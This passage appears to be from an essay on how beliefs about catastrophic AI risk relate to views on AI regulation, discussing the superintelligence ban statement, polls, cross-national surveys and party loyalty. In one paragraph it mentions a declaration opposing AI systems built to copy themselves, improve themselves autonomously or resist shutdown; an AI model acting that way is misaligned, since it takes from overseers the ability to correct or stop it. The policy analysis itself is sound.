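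Ball's objection concerns cost and power, so he could hold it however likely he thought catastrophe was. The objection is serious because researchers might need to build something close to a superintelligence to learn whether it was safe, and a strict regulator would forbid them to. But it counts against a badly designed prohibition more than against the aim. Others in the exchange pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without a world authority. Tegmark added that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is right, because an inspector can see whether children are working in a factory.

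Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. He also doubted that even human-level AI would arrive soon. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, saw a tension between these views. If superintelligence is far off, a ban on building it should restrict almost nothing for years, so there should be little reason to oppose it. Krishnan could answer that officials can't tell in advance which training run will lead to superintelligence, and might therefore stop ordinary ones. He would then be objecting to the side effects of enforcement, and his doubts about the technology would no longer explain his position.

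A poll the institute published with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the current, unregulated development. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow from the poll, because the other 95% could include people who were unsure or who wanted a regulated race.

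*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March by a later coalition, is more specific. It opposes systems designed to be able to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. It also calls for independent review, with the authority to prohibit development, before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people might not be able to control. The Sanders–Casar bill would require a similar approval, but before release rather than before development.

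### What the surveys have measured

Prominent cases show that a person's belief in the risk can differ from their position on policy, but not how often this happens. The best measurement comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States and China, in December 2025. Respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", and used another seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed that AI requires regulation.

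People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, after adjusting for age, education, income, ideology and other factors. This is a moderate gap, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The gaps by age and education were about as large, at 0.60 points between people over 65 and those under 35, and 0.66 between people with high and low levels of education. All the factors together, including country, explained only 15% of the variation in support.

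People in the middle of the risk scale supported regulation less than those who saw AI as an opportunity, by 0.21 points. If belief in the risk were the main influence on people's views, the middle group's support should have been between that of the other two groups. Perhaps people who choose the midpoint care less about AI, so they agree less strongly with any statement about it.

Lundgren and Tallberg then ran an experiment in which each person compared nine pairs of imaginary regulations. They randomly varied whether a regulation aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote it, and whether it was national or international. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, and the effect was larger among those who saw AI as risky. Left–right ideology made little difference.

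These results are a limited guide to politicians and executives for two reasons. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among highly educated, high-income people in professional or managerial jobs, a group that includes most politicians and executives. Lundgren and Tallberg also measured ideology by asking about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, not party membership.

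Party matters more among American officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local policymakers were less supportive of government AI regulation (the coefficient on party was −0.363) and of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. But this finding doesn't include belief in the risk, so Republicans who feared AI might still have opposed regulating it, or Republicans might have feared it less.

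Only one of these studies, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), asked specifically about control. In its statistical model of how survey answers depend on each other, 59.8% of people who thought current rules weren't strict enough had a strong fear of uncontrollable AI, compared with 28.7% of those who thought the rules were appropriate. Nearly 73% of people who called current rules too strict still supported legal requirements for AI, which suggests that many of them wanted different rules rather than no rules.

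Trust also affects policy preferences, though the findings conflict. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Perceived risk and trust in government both predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced systems, while people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant effect of trust in government on support for regulation in general, but people who trusted their government were more in favour of the government, rather than technology firms, writing the rules. The findings may differ because of the questions asked, since people with little trust in the government can still agree that AI "requires regulation", but a ban gives officials far more power.

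This is thin evidence for a claim about politicians and loss of control. Most of the surveys asked about AI risk in general, which includes scams and unemployment, and none of them measured what members of Congress believe. The method in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) could help. It uses a language model to label speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, with separate labels for the problem the speaker describes and the response the speaker wants. The model's input leaves out the speaker's party, and a speech can be labeled as describing both a threat and an opportunity. Researchers could do the same with congressional speeches about loss of control and count how many fall into each cell of the two-by-two table.

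### When the policy comes before the belief

In all these correlations, the policy position could be causing the belief about risk. A person who opposes regulation because of money, ideology or party may find it comfortable to believe that AI is harmless. Believing that AI is deadly may be useful to a company that wants regulation to protect it from rivals. Neither has to be lying, since people are good at persuading themselves of things that suit them.

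Each side makes this accusation against the other. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, told Raw Story that when he was governor, companies asking for regulation had really wanted less competition. That motive would explain why a company exaggerates the danger. Scott also said that anyone with a family "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, points instead to the "ton of money" flowing into the White House from big technology companies, which would explain why a politician plays the danger down. Finding a motive on either side doesn't show which belief is true.

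Party loyalty can work in the same way. Rutgers' surveys suggest that it did so for trust in AI, which fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans after Trump returned to office. Ball has warned that people may also turn against AI safety because their opponents have taken it up. Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates and has voted for both parties, tried to counter this in 2026. He already believed in the risk, and he publicly declared himself a Republican because he worried that AI safety was becoming a Democratic cause and wanted people to hear someone say, "I'm pro-AI safety and I'm Republican".

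The view of Steinhauser, Shapira's guest, is also hard to explain by party loyalty. He helped build the Tea Party movement and managed Senator John Cornyn's campaign, so his friends and clients were mostly on the side that has resisted regulation. He now earns his living from AI safety, which gives him a reason to keep his view but doesn't explain why he adopted it.

Divisions inside the Trump administration are useful evidence for the same reason. In May 2026, according to reports that Media Matters cites, Sacks argued against regulating AI models while Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed for greater barriers to models like Anthropic's Mythos. Both men were loyal to the president, so loyalty can't explain the difference. Their responsibilities might, because a defence secretary has to worry about cyberattacks. If so, Hegseth may have seen better evidence, or his department's interests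 may have shaped his view.

An experiment could separate these explanations among voters. Researchers would describe the same AI rule to everybody, tell a random half that Republicans had proposed it and the other half that Democrats had, then ask how dangerous AI is and whether they support the rule. If the party label changed people's support but not their estimate of the danger, party loyalty would be affecting their policy views directly. If it changed the estimate too, loyalty would be shaping the belief. In a second experiment, researchers would give some people new evidence about the danger and check whether their policy views changed. Bullock and colleagues cite a similar 2024 study on unemployment by Heinrich and Witko, in which telling people that AI might replace jobs increased support for regulation, but only among those who knew more about technology.

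Researchers can't experiment on senators' careers, so they have to rely more on when senators change their views. If Republicans in Congress begin to describe AI as dangerous after Trump's November promise of joint guardrails with Xi, without any new incident, they are probably following him. If their views change after a serious incident and before he has commented on it, the evidence is more likely to have persuaded them.

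Private answers would also help, because people don't always say in public what they believe. Tegmark told AI company employees who feared a backlash that they could email him a promise to sign the Statement on Superintelligence if a certain number of their colleagues did too. Until enough colleagues joined, the public couldn't have distinguished an employee who made that promise from one who thought the risk was nonsense.
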